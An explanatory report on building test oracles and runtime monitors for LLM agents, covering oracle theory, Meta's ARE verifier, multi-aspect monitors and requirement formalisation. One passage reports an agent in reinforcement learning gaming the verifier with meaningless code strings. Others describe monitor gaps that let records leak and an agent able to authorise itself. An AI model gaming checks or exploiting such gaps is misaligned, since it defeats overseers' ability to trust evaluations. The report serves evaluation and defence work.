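# Judging AI agents automatically against partly informal specifications

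## What a test oracle is and why AI agents are hard to judge

A test oracle is any procedure for deciding whether a program behaved acceptably in a given run. It can be a line of code that compares two numbers, a formal model of the program, or a person who judges the output. AI agents need oracles as much as other software does, but the usual ways of building them work poorly for agents.

An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions over many steps, mostly by calling software tools. It might look up an order, edit a file, send an email or move money. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, defines an agent similarly and adds that the outcome of each action informs the next decision. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to finish. A trace is the recorded sequence of events in a run, with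 their times. Many authors call this a "trajectory", and some include the model's written reasoning in it. The specification is the whole statement of how the agent should behave, in prose, logic or both. A clause is one requirement in the specification that an oracle can judge separately. The oracle returns a verdict of pass, fail or undecided.

### A refund agent

A fictional example makes these terms concrete. An invented shop lets an agent handle refund requests, under a specification with five clauses:

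- R1: Verify the customer's identity before any refund.
- R2: A refund over $200 needs a supervisor's approval from the preceding 24 hours.
- R3: Send the customer a confirmation within 10 minutes of the refund.
- R4: Never reveal one customer's data to another.
- R5: Be courteous, and make reasonable exceptions for hardship.

One run leaves this trace, which is equally fictional:

| Time | Event |
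| --- | --- |
| 09:00 | Customer requests a refund of $250 |
| 09:02 | Identity verified |
| 09:03 | Supervisor's approval requested |
| 09:05 | Refund issued |
| 09:06 | Supervisor's approval granted |
| 09:18 | Confirmation sent |

At the end the customer has the $250 and the account balance is right, so an oracle that checks only the balance passes the run. But the trace shows that the refund went out at 09:05, a minute before the approval arrived, which breaks R2, and that the confirmation went out 13 minutes after the refund, which breaks R3. R1 holds. The six events are not enough to judge R4 or R5, because they contain none of the agent's words and no record of whose data it opened. If the events of 09:05 and 09:06 were swapped, the agent would comply with R2 but the final balance would be the same, so no oracle that checks only the balance can tell the two runs apart.

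### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978. The fullest account of its meaning is *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues that draws on 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Programs that generate test inputs have improved a great deal, but generating more inputs helps little if a person has to check every output.

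Their definition starts from stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that can affect the program under test: an input, a setting, the contents of a database, a reset to the starting state. A response is anything a tester can observe, which includes outputs but also database contents, the timing of events and even the heat that the machine gives off. A practical test is a sequence of these with at least one stimulus and, after it, at least one observation. A test oracle D is then a partial function from such sequences to true or false:

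D : sequences of test activities ⇀ {true, false}

For a program that squares numbers, D accepts the stimulus *i* followed by the response *o* when *o* = *i*². "Partial" means that D may have no value for some sequences. For example, a checker for R3 can't evaluate a log without times. When D has no value, the verdict is "undecided". An oracle that can decide only some runs or some clauses is a partial oracle.

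Barr and colleagues also define a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. It is useful when a definite answer would take too much computation, or when testers can tolerate some imprecision. A language model that gives a run an 80% chance of complying with R5 would be an example.

To define when an oracle is mistaken, the survey postulates a "ground truth" oracle G, which has a value for every sequence a and is always right. Nobody can know G outside trivial cases, but it is useful for definitions. An oracle D is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is acceptable, and *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything acceptable. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete.

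This report calls the two errors false acceptance and false rejection to avoid confusion, since some writers on testing use "sound" for the opposite guarantee. A *false acceptance* occurs when an oracle passes a run that breaks the specification, as the balance check does with the refund run. A *false rejection* occurs when an oracle fails a run that meets the specification. For example, if a programmer misreads R3 and starts the 10-minute clock at the customer's request, the checker will fail a run with the refund at minute 8 and the confirmation at minute 12, even though that run complies with R3. An undecided verdict is neither kind of error, so an oracle that returned "undecided" for every run would make no errors but be useless. Error rates therefore mean little without the share of runs that the oracle decided.

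For probabilistic oracles the survey relaxes the requirement. Soundness then asks that whenever the chance of a "true" exceeds one half by some real margin ε, the sequence be acceptable:

P(D̃(w) = 1) > ½ + ε ⇒ G(w)

Completeness is the same implication reversed. Given such a margin, a tester can reach any desired level of confidence by sampling the oracle repeatedly on the same run. Repeated sampling corrects only random errors. If an oracle regularly mistakes "approval requested" for an approval, the condition fails for the refund run, and further samples give the same wrong verdict.

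### Where oracles come from

The survey sorts its 694 publications by where the oracle's information comes from. Of these, 317 cover specified oracles, 245 cover derived oracles, and 76 cover implicit oracles. The remaining 56 deal with cases where no automated oracle exists and a human has to judge.

A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification. This approach suits R1 to R3 because they concern events, amounts and times. Barr and colleagues name three obstacles. Often no formal specification exists. If one does, it abstracts from the real system, so it can leave out behaviour that matters or allow behaviour that cannot happen. Someone also has to match its abstract terms with concrete output. For example, the "approval" in R2 might appear in the shop's systems as a ticket that changed status, or as a chat message from a supervisor that reads "fine by me".

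Derived oracles draw on other material, such as documentation, past executions or an earlier version of the program. Much of this work goes back to a problem Elaine Weyuker posed in 1982 about testing programs that were written to find answers nobody yet knew. One solution, which she developed with Davis, is the pseudo-oracle, a second version of the program written by an independent team. The tester compares the results of the two versions. Another solution is the metamorphic relation, which must hold between several executions of the program. If a program computes *e*ˣ, its results for 0.3 and −0.3 should multiply to 1, and a tester can check this without knowing either correct value. Similarly, the refund agent should make the same decision for two customers who have identical orders but different names.

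A tester can also recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. DevelopSense, a website on software testing, gives the example of a cosine function that returns 4.2, which must be wrong because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Similarly, a tester can tell that an agent was wrong to issue a refund before it was approved, even though nobody could write out the one ideal refund conversation.

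Derived oracles repeat the errors in their sources. Two independent versions of a program can share a mistake, and if an earlier version has a bug, comparing a new version against it treats the bug as correct behavior. The survey reports on Daikon, a tool that monitors a program's execution and infers rules that seemed to hold throughout. Such inference often yields incorrect or irrelevant rules, and human review doesn't reliably catch them. In one study of Java programs, reviewers misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

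Implicit oracles use general knowledge, such as the fact that a crash, a deadlock or a memory leak is nearly always a fault. An exception is a program designed to find crashes, which is supposed to cause them. Implicit oracles need no specification or domain knowledge, and for an agent they would catch an endless loop or a tool call that never returns. They would flag nothing in the refund trace, because every step completed normally.

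That leaves people as the oracle, who bring norms and domain knowledge that no document contains. Writing oracles and evaluating results takes them considerable effort, so research on the human oracle mostly tries to shorten the material they review or make it easier to understand. Agents make that material longer. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that the trace of a long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

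### What agents add

Ordinary tests often fix an input and an expected output. For agents, Huo and colleagues describe correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that one request has a range of acceptable responses, and what counts as acceptable can depend on whether, say, a product manager or a technical lead is asking. The intermediate steps can vary too. The refund agent may ask for the order number before or after it verifies identity, and may apologise once, twice or not at all. An oracle that compares each run with a single reference run will therefore produce many false rejections. Loosening the comparison brings in false acceptances, unless whoever loosens it knows which differences matter. As R2 shows, a good run and a bad one can differ only in the order of two adjacent lines.

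Runs also differ when the input stays the same, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A test can pass one day and fail the next with no change to the agent. An oracle judges one run, but the people who release an agent want to know how reliable it is, which takes many runs to estimate. Suppose the refund agent breaks R2 in 5% of runs, independently each time. The probability that 20 runs all show no violation is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It takes 59 runs to bring that probability below 5%, assuming the oracle never errs.

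Even a large sample of test runs supports a narrower conclusion about an agent than about ordinary software. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions, all of which agents weaken. One is that testers can bound the possible behaviour well enough for a sample to represent it. But an agent chooses its own sources and tools, and each step's output becomes the next step's input, so variation in one step can carry into later ones, unlike variation in a single answer. Testers also assume that evidence stays current, but an agent that retains memory may behave differently a week later even if nobody has declared a change. The paper is about military systems, but neither point depends on that. They think the test evidence may be good, but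 the inference from tested behaviour to behaviour in the field is weak.

A chatbot can be judged by its answer alone, but an agent also acts on outside systems, and its answer may misreport what it did. It can say that it issued a refund when it didn't, or issue the refund twice and mention it once. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of issue reports about agents, concludes that an oracle cannot rely on the final response alone, especially where errors are silent or the agent fabricates statements. It proposes oracles that check the agent's claims against records of what happened. Such records also help developers find the cause of a failure. Ge and colleagues report that users of Claude Research, an Anthropic system that delegates searches to several agents at once, complained that it missed readily available information. Until the developers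 added tracing, they could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, bad choices of source or failing tools.

An oracle that reads outside systems can introduce errors because it has to interact with the systems it is judging. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes one such defect in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. To work out what the database should look like at the end of a task, the benchmark's oracle resets the database, carries out a reference solution and leaves the result in place. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which captures the agent's result before the reset. But Chen's evaluation software scored each run again after the session had ended, when the database held the reference solution, so it compared the reference solution with itself. It recorded 4,194 database passes in 4,320 runs.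 When Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, only 2,883 passed, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The drop ranged from 24 to 34 percentage points depending on the agent, enough to change which agent ranked first. The false acceptances came from a mismatch between the benchmark's software and Chen's. Chen argues that such faults go unnoticed because people use the oracle in every test run but rarely test the oracle itself.

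The last difficulty is that few organisations specify an agent's behaviour in formal logic; they write policies, instructions and handbooks. Barr and colleagues noted that software documentation is similarly partial and ambiguous, but that developers actually write it. Of the five stages of development that Ge and colleagues cover in research on agents, testing has the largest share of contributions so far and requirements the smallest. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only about 7–8% of tests concerned qualities such as security, privacy, performance and compliance with policy. Tests of a clause like R4 would belong to that group.

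When rules are written in prose, it can also be unclear whether G, the oracle that is always right, exists. G makes good sense for R3, which can be checked against a clock, but it may not exist for R5. If the customer had written at 09:04 that her rent was due at 09:05 and that she would lose her flat without the money, two supervisors reading the same five clauses might disagree. One might call the early refund a reasonable exception for hardship, while the other might reply that R5 is about tone and small favours and does not permit ignoring R2. The survey allows for the view that correctness is a subjective human assessment, in which case an oracle for R5 can at best agree with the people whose judgement counts. Someone then has to decide who those people are and what the verdict should be when they disagree.

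## Splitting one verdict into separate checks

A single verdict on the refund agent has to cover the amount paid, the order of events, the time of a message, the handling of personal data and the tone of a conversation. These need different evidence and methods, so it helps to split the oracle into smaller checks and add a rule that combines their verdicts. A designer can split by clause, with one check per requirement, or by aspect, with separate checks for results, for order and timing, for safety and for the meaning of text. Many oracles need both, because one clause can have several aspects. For example, R3 sets a time limit, but only the text of the message shows whether it is a confirmation.

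Splitting the refund agent's five clauses both ways gives nine checks. The last column shows each check's verdict on the fictional run, which had an early refund and a late confirmation.

| Clause | Check | Aspect | Evidence | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | Identity check comes before the refund | Order | Event log | Pass |
| R2 | Refund exceeds $200, so the clause applies | Result | Payment record | Yes |
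| R2 | A supervisor approved this refund in the preceding 24 hours | Order and timing | Approval log | Fail |
| R3 | A message went out within 10 minutes | Timing | Event log | Fail |
| R3 | The message confirms the refund | Meaning | Message text | Undecided |
| R4 | Agent opened only this customer's records | Safety | Access log | Undecided |
| R4 | No message contains another customer's data | Safety, meaning | Message text | Undecided |
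| R5 | Agent was courteous | Meaning | Conversation | Undecided |
| R5 | Agent made an exception where hardship called for one | Meaning | Conversation, shop's practice | Undecided |

Separate results are more useful to a developer than a single "fail". Here they show that the agent verified the customer but mishandled the approval and the deadline, and that five checks lack the evidence they need. A developer can also test and fix each check without changing the others.

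### What is right, and how to compare

Each check can be split further by function. *What Test Oracle Should I Use for Effective GUI Testing?* (Memon, Banerjee and Nagarajan, 2003) defines an oracle as two parts: the *oracle information*, which represents the expected output, and the *oracle procedure*, which compares it with the actual output. For this it cites *Specification-based Test Oracles for Reactive Systems* (Richardson, Aha and O'Malley, 1992), which argued that testers should derive oracles from specifications. The 1992 paper also gave an early argument for splitting by aspect. Engineers often specify complex systems in several languages, each suited to one kind of behaviour, and the oracles should reflect that variety.

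Memon and colleagues illustrate the two parts with a spreadsheet. The information can be the expected values of all cells or of one cell, and the procedure can require an exact match or only check that a value falls within a range. These choices give four oracles for the same program. For R2, the information is the rule, including its $200 threshold and 24-hour window. The procedure finds the refund in the log, searches the preceding 24 hours for an approval and returns a verdict. If the shop raises the threshold to $300, only the information changes.

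Their design also has an execution monitor, which obtains the program's actual state for the comparison. The monitor can fail while the other two parts work, as happened in Chen's τ-bench case, where the evaluation software read the wrong database as the agent's result.

To find out how much the choice of oracle matters, Memon and colleagues made 100 faulty versions of each of four office programs, with one fault per version, and ran 600 test cases on every version. They varied the information the oracle compared, from the properties of a single button or text field to those of every window. They also varied how often it compared them, from after every event to once at the end. Together, these choices gave 11 workable combinations. An oracle that checked only the button or field in use found very few of the faults. Checking all visible windows found more in almost every program, and checking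 beyond those added little. Comparing the complete state once, after the last event, took little computation and found about as many faults as the oracle that took the most.

That last result implies that most of the planted faults were still visible when a test ended. But the final balance doesn't show the early refund, so an end-of-run comparison can't replace the table's checks on order. Memon and colleagues could take their expected states from a version of each program that they presumed correct, but for an agent, someone usually has to write the oracle information.

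### The ARE verifier

*ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) describes Agents Research Environments (ARE), Meta's platform for running agents in simulated environments. Gaia2, a benchmark built on the platform, has 1,120 tasks on a simulated smartphone with apps such as email, calendar, taxis and shopping. In one task, the agent has to message several colleagues to ask who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes.

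The verifier takes two inputs: the agent's trace and a reference solution from a human annotator. The reference contains only write actions, which change something in an app, such as sending an email. It leaves out read actions, such as searching an inbox, because many different searches can lead to the same correct result. The annotator chooses the smallest set of write actions that completes the task and links each one to the actions or events it depends on. The verifier then works through these steps:

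1. It counts how often the agent called each write tool. If the counts differ from the reference, the run fails at once.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each comes after everything it depends on.
3. For each reference action, it looks for an agent action that used the same tool and that it has not already paired with something else. It then compares the details. Identifiers, such as the number of the email to which the agent is replying, must match exactly. For free text, a language model receives the user's task, both texts and guidelines for that tool, and decides whether the texts are equivalent.
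4. It checks that everything the reference action depends on has already found a match earlier in the agent's run. If A and B both depend on C, the agent may do C, A, B or C, B, A, but not A first.
5. If the reference specifies a delay of more than a second, it measures the agent's delay from the matching earlier action. The agent may act from 5 seconds before the target time to 25 seconds after it.
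6. It passes the run if every reference action has found a match, and otherwise fails it.

Some tasks have several turns, with the agent continuing after the user or another person replies. The verifier runs after each turn, and the next turn starts only if that turn passed. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the benchmark, groups the checks under consistency, causality, timing and completeness.

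If the reference made the refund depend on the approval, this procedure would correctly fail the run with the early refund, because the verifier would look for a refund after 09:06 and find none. It would handle other clauses less well. The verifier ignores read actions, so it could not judge R1 if the agent verified identity by looking at a customer file. It would also miss an agent that opened an unrelated customer's file without writing anything. R3 sets a deadline, but the timing step tests for a target moment. A confirmation after one minute complies with R3 but would fail against a reference that placed it at minute five.

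The verifier also assumes that no two sets of write actions are equally good. If the reference uses the Chats app and the agent sends the same text through Messages, the run fails. Gaia2's tasks therefore state the user's preferences precisely enough to leave only one solution. A shop can't be that precise with a clause as open as R5.

#### How accurate it is

The researchers first altered reference solutions in ways that should or should not change the verdict, and checked that the verifier responded correctly. Such tests catch only errors that somebody anticipated, so the researchers then ran agents based on various models on Gaia2 tasks and labelled 450 of the runs by hand as successes or failures. They compared the verifier with a language-model judge, which is a language model prompted to give a verdict on another model's run. The judge received all the agent's actions and all the criteria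 in one prompt. Both the verifier and the judge used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| | ARE verifier | Language-model judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with human labels | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Precision: share of passed runs that were successes | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Recall: share of successes that it passed | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Nearly half of the runs that the judge passed were actually failures. The published rates imply that about 140 of the 450 runs (31%) succeeded. If so, the judge passed about 100 of the 310 failed runs, and the ARE verifier passed one or two.

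The difference is large, but it doesn't measure the value of splitting alone. The ARE verifier also hands most of the pieces to ordinary code, which does not miscount, and leaves the language model only narrow questions about pairs of texts. The comparison also used one fairly weak judge, so a newer model with the same single prompt might come closer. Inside the ARE verifier, however, a more capable model did not help. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 in place of Llama, precision was 0.98 and recall fell to 0.89, perhaps because the researchers had tuned the prompts for Llama. The human labels recorded the verdict that the verifier ought to return, so agreement with them shows whether it applies its reference faithfully more than whether a user would have been content with a different solution.

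#### How an agent fooled it

Meta's researchers also used an early version of the verifier in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat whatever earns a high score. On search tasks, where the only write action is the final message to the user, the agent learned to fool the verifier by filling that message with increasingly complex strings of code. The language model that compared the texts accepted these strings even though they contained no meaningful answer.

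Search tasks are a weak point because the counts, dependencies and timing constrain almost nothing when there is only one action, so the verdict rests on a single text comparison. *ARE* reports that adding another language-model check, on the general style of the agent's messages regardless of the task, stopped the exploit in later experiments. The verifier's precision of 0.99 on ordinary benchmark runs therefore doesn't show how well it resists an agent rewarded during training for passing it.

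### Splitting a clause into place, time and meaning

The ARE verifier needs a worked solution for every task. An oracle for a standing policy has to judge runs for which nobody has written a solution in advance, including runs in which the agent should do nothing. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) check runs against general rules instead of worked solutions. Their main example is a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations for an army, which includes choosing landing zones, requesting clearances and sharing casualty records with hospitals.

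One approach splits each policy clause into a spatial, a temporal and a semantic part. Each part has its own monitor, an oracle that checks a trace while the agent is still producing it. The monitors judge each tool call on a copy of the simulated world, and the call takes effect only if the combined verdict allows it.

The spatial part covers both physical places and places where data can be. It uses a graph, which is a set of points joined by links. Some points are landing zones and threats, with links measured in kilometres. Others are computers, each belonging to a domain such as "medical" or "partner". A link between two computers has weight 0 if they are in the same domain and 1 if they are not. To check a rule that casualty records must stay in medical domains, the monitor looks for a path of open channels from a record to a forbidden computer. If the agent opens a channel that completes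 such a path, the monitor can flag it before any record moves.

The temporal part checks whether the required earlier events have happened. A launch, for example, requires a clearance and a launch authority within a set period. The semantic part examines text to determine whether a record contains casualty identifiers and whether a supposedly anonymous summary still contains them.

Kekatos and colleagues give a technical reason for checking spatial properties separately from temporal ones. The first-order temporal logic they use for the temporal part can describe the order of events and the time between them, but no fixed formula in it can express "reachable by some path" for graphs of every size. An engineer could list all the paths in a small graph that never changes, but the agent can open new channels during a run, which would make the list out of date. Kekatos and colleagues don't claim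 that three parts are necessary or that a single monitor for everything is impossible.

#### Four verdicts and a guard

Each part returns one of four verdicts: satisfied (⊤), presumably satisfied (⊤ₚ), presumably violated (⊥ₚ) or violated (⊥). The middle two indicate that the judgement came from a fallible heuristic, such as a keyword search, and not from a definite fact such as a classification mark. The combined verdict is the worst of the three, in the order

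⊤ ≺ ⊤ₚ ≺ ⊥ₚ ≺ ⊥

An operator then chooses a blocking policy. Under the default policy, the system blocks only definite violations and passes presumed ones to a person. Under the precautionary policy, it blocks both.

Taking the worst verdict is not enough on its own. One rule bars aircraft flying under the protective medical marking from carrying anything outside their medical function. In the example, the agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list's free-text description to mention ammunition, and crosses the line. Flying across the line is lawful, so the spatial part can't treat a crossing as a violation, even though the rule applies only to aircraft that cross.

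Kekatos and colleagues therefore give a clause a set of *guards*, conditions that determine whether it applies. If any guard is false, the clause counts as satisfied, and if all are true, its verdict is the worst verdict among the parts that state the obligation. R2 has the same structure, with "the refund exceeds $200" as its guard. Adding a guard can never cause a new refusal, which protects compliant agents, but a guard that is wrongly false turns the clause off without warning. For example, if the payment record lists $250 as 250 cents, R2 passes regardless of what the agent did.

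#### What happened when they removed parts

For the evacuation agent, Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless runs. They then ran the attacks with some parts switched off.

| Parts in use | Attacks that succeeded, of 9 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9 (100%) |
| Any one part | 7 (78%) |
| Spatial and temporal | 5 (56%) |
| Temporal and semantic | 4 (44%) |
| Spatial and semantic | 3 (33%) |
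| All three, default policy | 1 (11%) |
| All three, precautionary policy | 0 |

None of these versions refused a harmless run. The one success under the default policy is borderline because the system sent that call to an operator.

The semantic part also supplies labels that the other two parts need, so the contributions of the three can't simply be added together. For example, the spatial monitor cannot protect a casualty record until something has identified it as one. When the researchers supplied the labels by other means, the spatial and temporal parts together let through 33% of attacks instead of 56%. Much of the semantic part's contribution is therefore labelling events for the logic, and this division of labour matters for judging order and timing in general. The remaining attacks could be caught only by reading the content as the agent acted. In one, the agent wrote a summary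 that still identified casualties, and nobody could have labelled that text in advance.

With zero successes in only nine attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends to 29.9%. Kekatos and colleagues therefore generated 400 runs per setting, varying the distances, deadlines, channels and position of the decisive step. The full system missed no attacks, with an upper limit of 1.8%, while the best pair of parts missed 27.7%. The generated runs also exposed a bug. One tool looked up authorisations by the destination's domain and another by the partner's name, so the system refused all 33 legitimate runs that opened a channel with proper authority. The handwritten attack could not reveal this mismatch because it never involved a valid authorisation.

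The larger test has other limits. The researchers designed the attacks against their own rules, and the generated runs are variations on the same seven families. A second military setting, on supply convoys, gave identical results, but they had built it with the same structure as the first. The semantic monitor is a fixed list of keywords, which an attacker could evade by paraphrasing. The temporal monitor has better support, because an independent program, MonPoly, flagged the same six violations. Most tests used scripted agents. The one test with a language model used Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, for 12 episodes per condition. When its input contained a malicious instruction, the model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 episodes without monitoring and in none of 12 with monitoring.

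The researchers also attacked the system around the monitors and found two serious gaps. The spatial check didn't cover three of the tools that could place a record somewhere, so an agent could copy a record to a forbidden computer without triggering any rule. The agent also had access to the tool that granted release authority, so it could authorise itself. The researchers fixed both gaps, the second by recording who issued each authorisation. The refund agent would have the same problem if it could set the status of an approval ticket, because it could then satisfy R2 at will even if every check on R2 were correct.

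### Combining the verdicts

Each check returns pass, fail or undecided, and taking the worst of these verdicts combines them like an ordinary "and". A run fails if any check fails, passes if all checks pass, and is undecided otherwise. The refund run fails because of R2 and R3, and the five undecided checks make no difference. In a second run with a timely approval and a prompt confirmation, no check fails, but the same five are undecided, so the overall verdict is undecided. If at least one check always lacks the evidence it needs, the oracle can fail runs but never pass one.

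Partial coverage compounds in the same way. If each of five checks can decide 90% of runs, independently of the others, all five can decide only 59% of runs (0.9⁵). So 41% of good runs end up undecided even if no check ever errs.

Passing undecided runs lets violations through, failing them rejects good runs, and sending them to a person avoids both problems but takes time. The blocking policies of Kekatos and colleagues make this choice explicit for presumed violations. In their test, the stricter policy blocked no more harmless runs than the looser one, but nine harmless runs are too few to show that this would hold elsewhere.

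Their system instead counts a statement as false when the value it depends on isn't recorded, so whether the agent passes depends on how the statement is worded. If a record has no known location, "the record is outside its permitted domain" counts as false and the agent passes. If the approval log is missing, "a supervisor approved this refund" also counts as false, but the agent fails R2. If the system could return "undecided", both checks would get that result.

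#### How errors add up

Two rates describe a check's errors. Its *sensitivity* is the share of violating runs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of compliant runs that it passes. (The recall of the ARE verifier is a specificity in this sense.) A good run has to pass every check, so if the errors are independent, the specificities multiply. For five checks with a specificity of 0.98 each:

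0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

With five independent checks that each reject 2% of good runs, the combined oracle rejects about 9.6%. With ten checks it rejects 18%, and with twenty, 33%. To keep the total at 2% with five checks, each would need a specificity of about 0.996. If the checks tend to err on the same runs, the total is lower, but it can't fall below the 2% of a single check. However the errors are related, the total for five checks can't exceed 5 × 2% = 10%.

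Splitting the verdict hardly improves sensitivity when a run breaks only one clause, because catching the violation depends almost entirely on that clause's check. Suppose a run breaks only R2, and the R2 check has a sensitivity of 0.90. That check misses the violation in 10% of such runs. The other four checks don't test for it, but each has a 2% chance of failing the run by mistake. The oracle therefore flags 1 − 0.10 × 0.98⁴, or about 91%, of these runs.

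The effect on a developer's workload depends on how common violations are. If 50 of 1,000 runs each break one clause, the five checks correctly flag about 45 of them and wrongly flag about 91 of the 950 good runs, so only about a third of the flagged runs are real violations. A single check with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 would flag 45 correctly and 19 wrongly. This comparison is a bit unfair to the split oracle, since a single check with those rates for all five clauses may not exist. But it shows why exact code is so valuable for most of the parts, since a correct comparison of two timestamps, for example, adds no random errors to the total.

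#### When "and" is the wrong rule

A plain "and" assumes that every clause binds in every run. If the shop reads R5 to mean that hardship can excuse a late approval, the correct combination is

R1 and (R2 or a justified exception) and R3 and R4 and courtesy

An "or" takes the better of its two verdicts. In the refund run, R2 fails, but it is undecided whether an exception was justified, so the bracket is undecided too. The run still fails because the confirmation was late. If the confirmation had been on time, the verdict would have been "fail" or "undecided", depending on how R5 is read. The combining rule is therefore part of the specification, and a programmer who joins every check with "and" is choosing an interpretation of R5 on the shop's behalf.

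Averaging the clause verdicts would avoid the question, but it would count serious and minor violations equally. A run that obeyed four of five clauses but leaked a stranger's address would score 0.8, the same as a run whose only violation was being curt.

### Violations that lie between the parts

Separate checks can all pass a run that breaks the specification. R2 offers an easy way to make this mistake. A programmer might split it into one check that a supervisor's approval came before the refund, and another that a supervisor approved *this* refund. Now suppose the supervisor had approved a different customer's refund at 08:30. The first check finds that approval and passes. The second finds the approval from 09:06, which is for the right refund but came too late, and also passes. In logical notation, R2 requires

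∃a (before(a) ∧ for-this-refund(a))

meaning that one and the same approval has both properties. The split version requires only

∃a before(a) ∧ ∃b for-this-refund(b)

which two different approvals can satisfy. The second formula is weaker, and the difference between them is a source of false acceptances that no improvement to either check will remove.

The designs above avoid this by making the parts refer to the same thing. The ARE verifier pairs each reference action with one agent action and tests the details, dependencies and timing of that pair. Kekatos and colleagues include the objects in the rule, so that an authority to release one casualty's record to one partner does not count for another casualty. One of their nine attacks relied on that substitution. Their three monitors also read the same stream of events, and every fact that one tool call makes true gets the same timestamp.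 If a monitor received those facts as separate moments, the time limits would silently shift.

Some violations consist of several actions that are each allowed on their own. If the refund agent pays the $250 as two refunds of $125, neither exceeds $200, so R2 doesn't apply. Kekatos and colleagues compared their system with a simpler guardrail that judged each tool call without any memory of earlier ones. The simpler guardrail let through 67% of the attacks and blocked a third of the harmless runs, because it had no record of whether an earlier authorisation had made a release legitimate. With memory, the refund oracle could add up all refunds on an order and compare the total with the threshold. But the designer would first have to think of that rule, and R2 as the shop wrote it doesn't mention totals.

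A judge that reads the whole run might catch the two payments without a rule for them. It could be added to the separate checks, much as Meta's researchers added a general check on messages after their agent got past the text comparison. But such a judge can also reject many good runs. The language-model judge in Meta's test passed only 83% of successful runs. Suppose a run must pass a judge with that rate as well as five checks, each with a specificity of 0.98. If errors are independent, adding the judge lowers the share of good runs that pass from 90% to 75%. Sending the judge's rejections to a person instead of counting them as failures would avoid losing those good runs, but someone would have to review each rejection.

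## Turning written requirements into rules a program can check

The checks on R1 to R3 compare events, amounts and times, but the shop wrote its requirements as sentences. Before a program can check a sentence, someone has to restate it in a language with an exact meaning, which engineers call formalisation. The usual target is temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Most of the research below uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to "and", "or", "not" and "if–then": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Language models can write such formulas in seconds, so the main difficulty now is finding out whether a formula means what the shop meant.

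### What goes wrong in prose

Written requirements fall short of a checkable rule in at least six ways:

- **Ambiguous scope:** "If the name and address do not match the order, refuse the refund." The agent could refuse when either one differs, or only when both do.
- **Missing times:** "Pass complaints to a supervisor as soon as possible" sets no deadline that a clock could test.
- **Undefined terms:** R5 asks for "reasonable exceptions", and nobody has written down what makes an exception reasonable.
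- **Conflicting clauses:** One page of a handbook promises an answer to every refund request on the same day, and another forbids handling refunds on Sundays.
- **Unstated exceptions:** R3 demands a confirmation within 10 minutes, even for a customer who has asked the shop never to write to her.
- **Unwritten requirements:** None of the five clauses forbids refunding the same order twice, or paying back more than the customer spent.

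*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. A vague requirement leaves out something the rule needs, such as a time, a number or a logical link. An ambiguous one has two or more plausible readings. Each problem calls for a different question to the requirement's author, such as "how soon?" for a missing deadline or "either or both?" for the name and address.

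A program can look for both defects one sentence at a time, but it has to compare clauses to find a conflict. Unstated exceptions and unwritten requirements are even harder to find because the text contains no sign of them. They have to come from people who know the business, or from runs that passed every rule but that everyone agrees were wrong.

### From a sentence to a formula

Translation starts by splitting the text into parts. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents REQ2LTL, a tool for aerospace requirements, which are often long and deeply nested. A language model turns each requirement into a tree. The branches are scopes, such as "always" or "in navigation mode", and relations, such as "if–then" and "until". The leaves are elementary statements, such as "temperature exceeds 50". An ordinary program then checks the tree and converts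 it into a formula by fixed rules, so the language model doesn't have to assemble the whole formula.

Splitting a requirement can leave part of it out. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real specification documents. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call could talk, and everyone else could only listen. Many of the formulas the models wrote for it covered only the talker or only the listeners.

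The next step is to define the elementary statements. In a working oracle, a component called the labeller checks whether each statement is true at a given moment, for example by looking for an entry in the approval log. Models are good at finding these statements, and GPT-4o picked out 98.5% of those in the aerospace requirements. But Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often packed several conditions into one statement, or defined "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful" as two separate statements, which the logic then allows to be true at once.

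*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates written requirements into LTL formulas, using small models that a company can run on its own machines. The tool searches a store of sentence–formula pairs and shows the model those that most resemble the new requirement. While the model writes, a program called SynCode blocks any next word fragment that would break the grammar of LTL. A parser then checks the finished formula and sends any errors back to the model.

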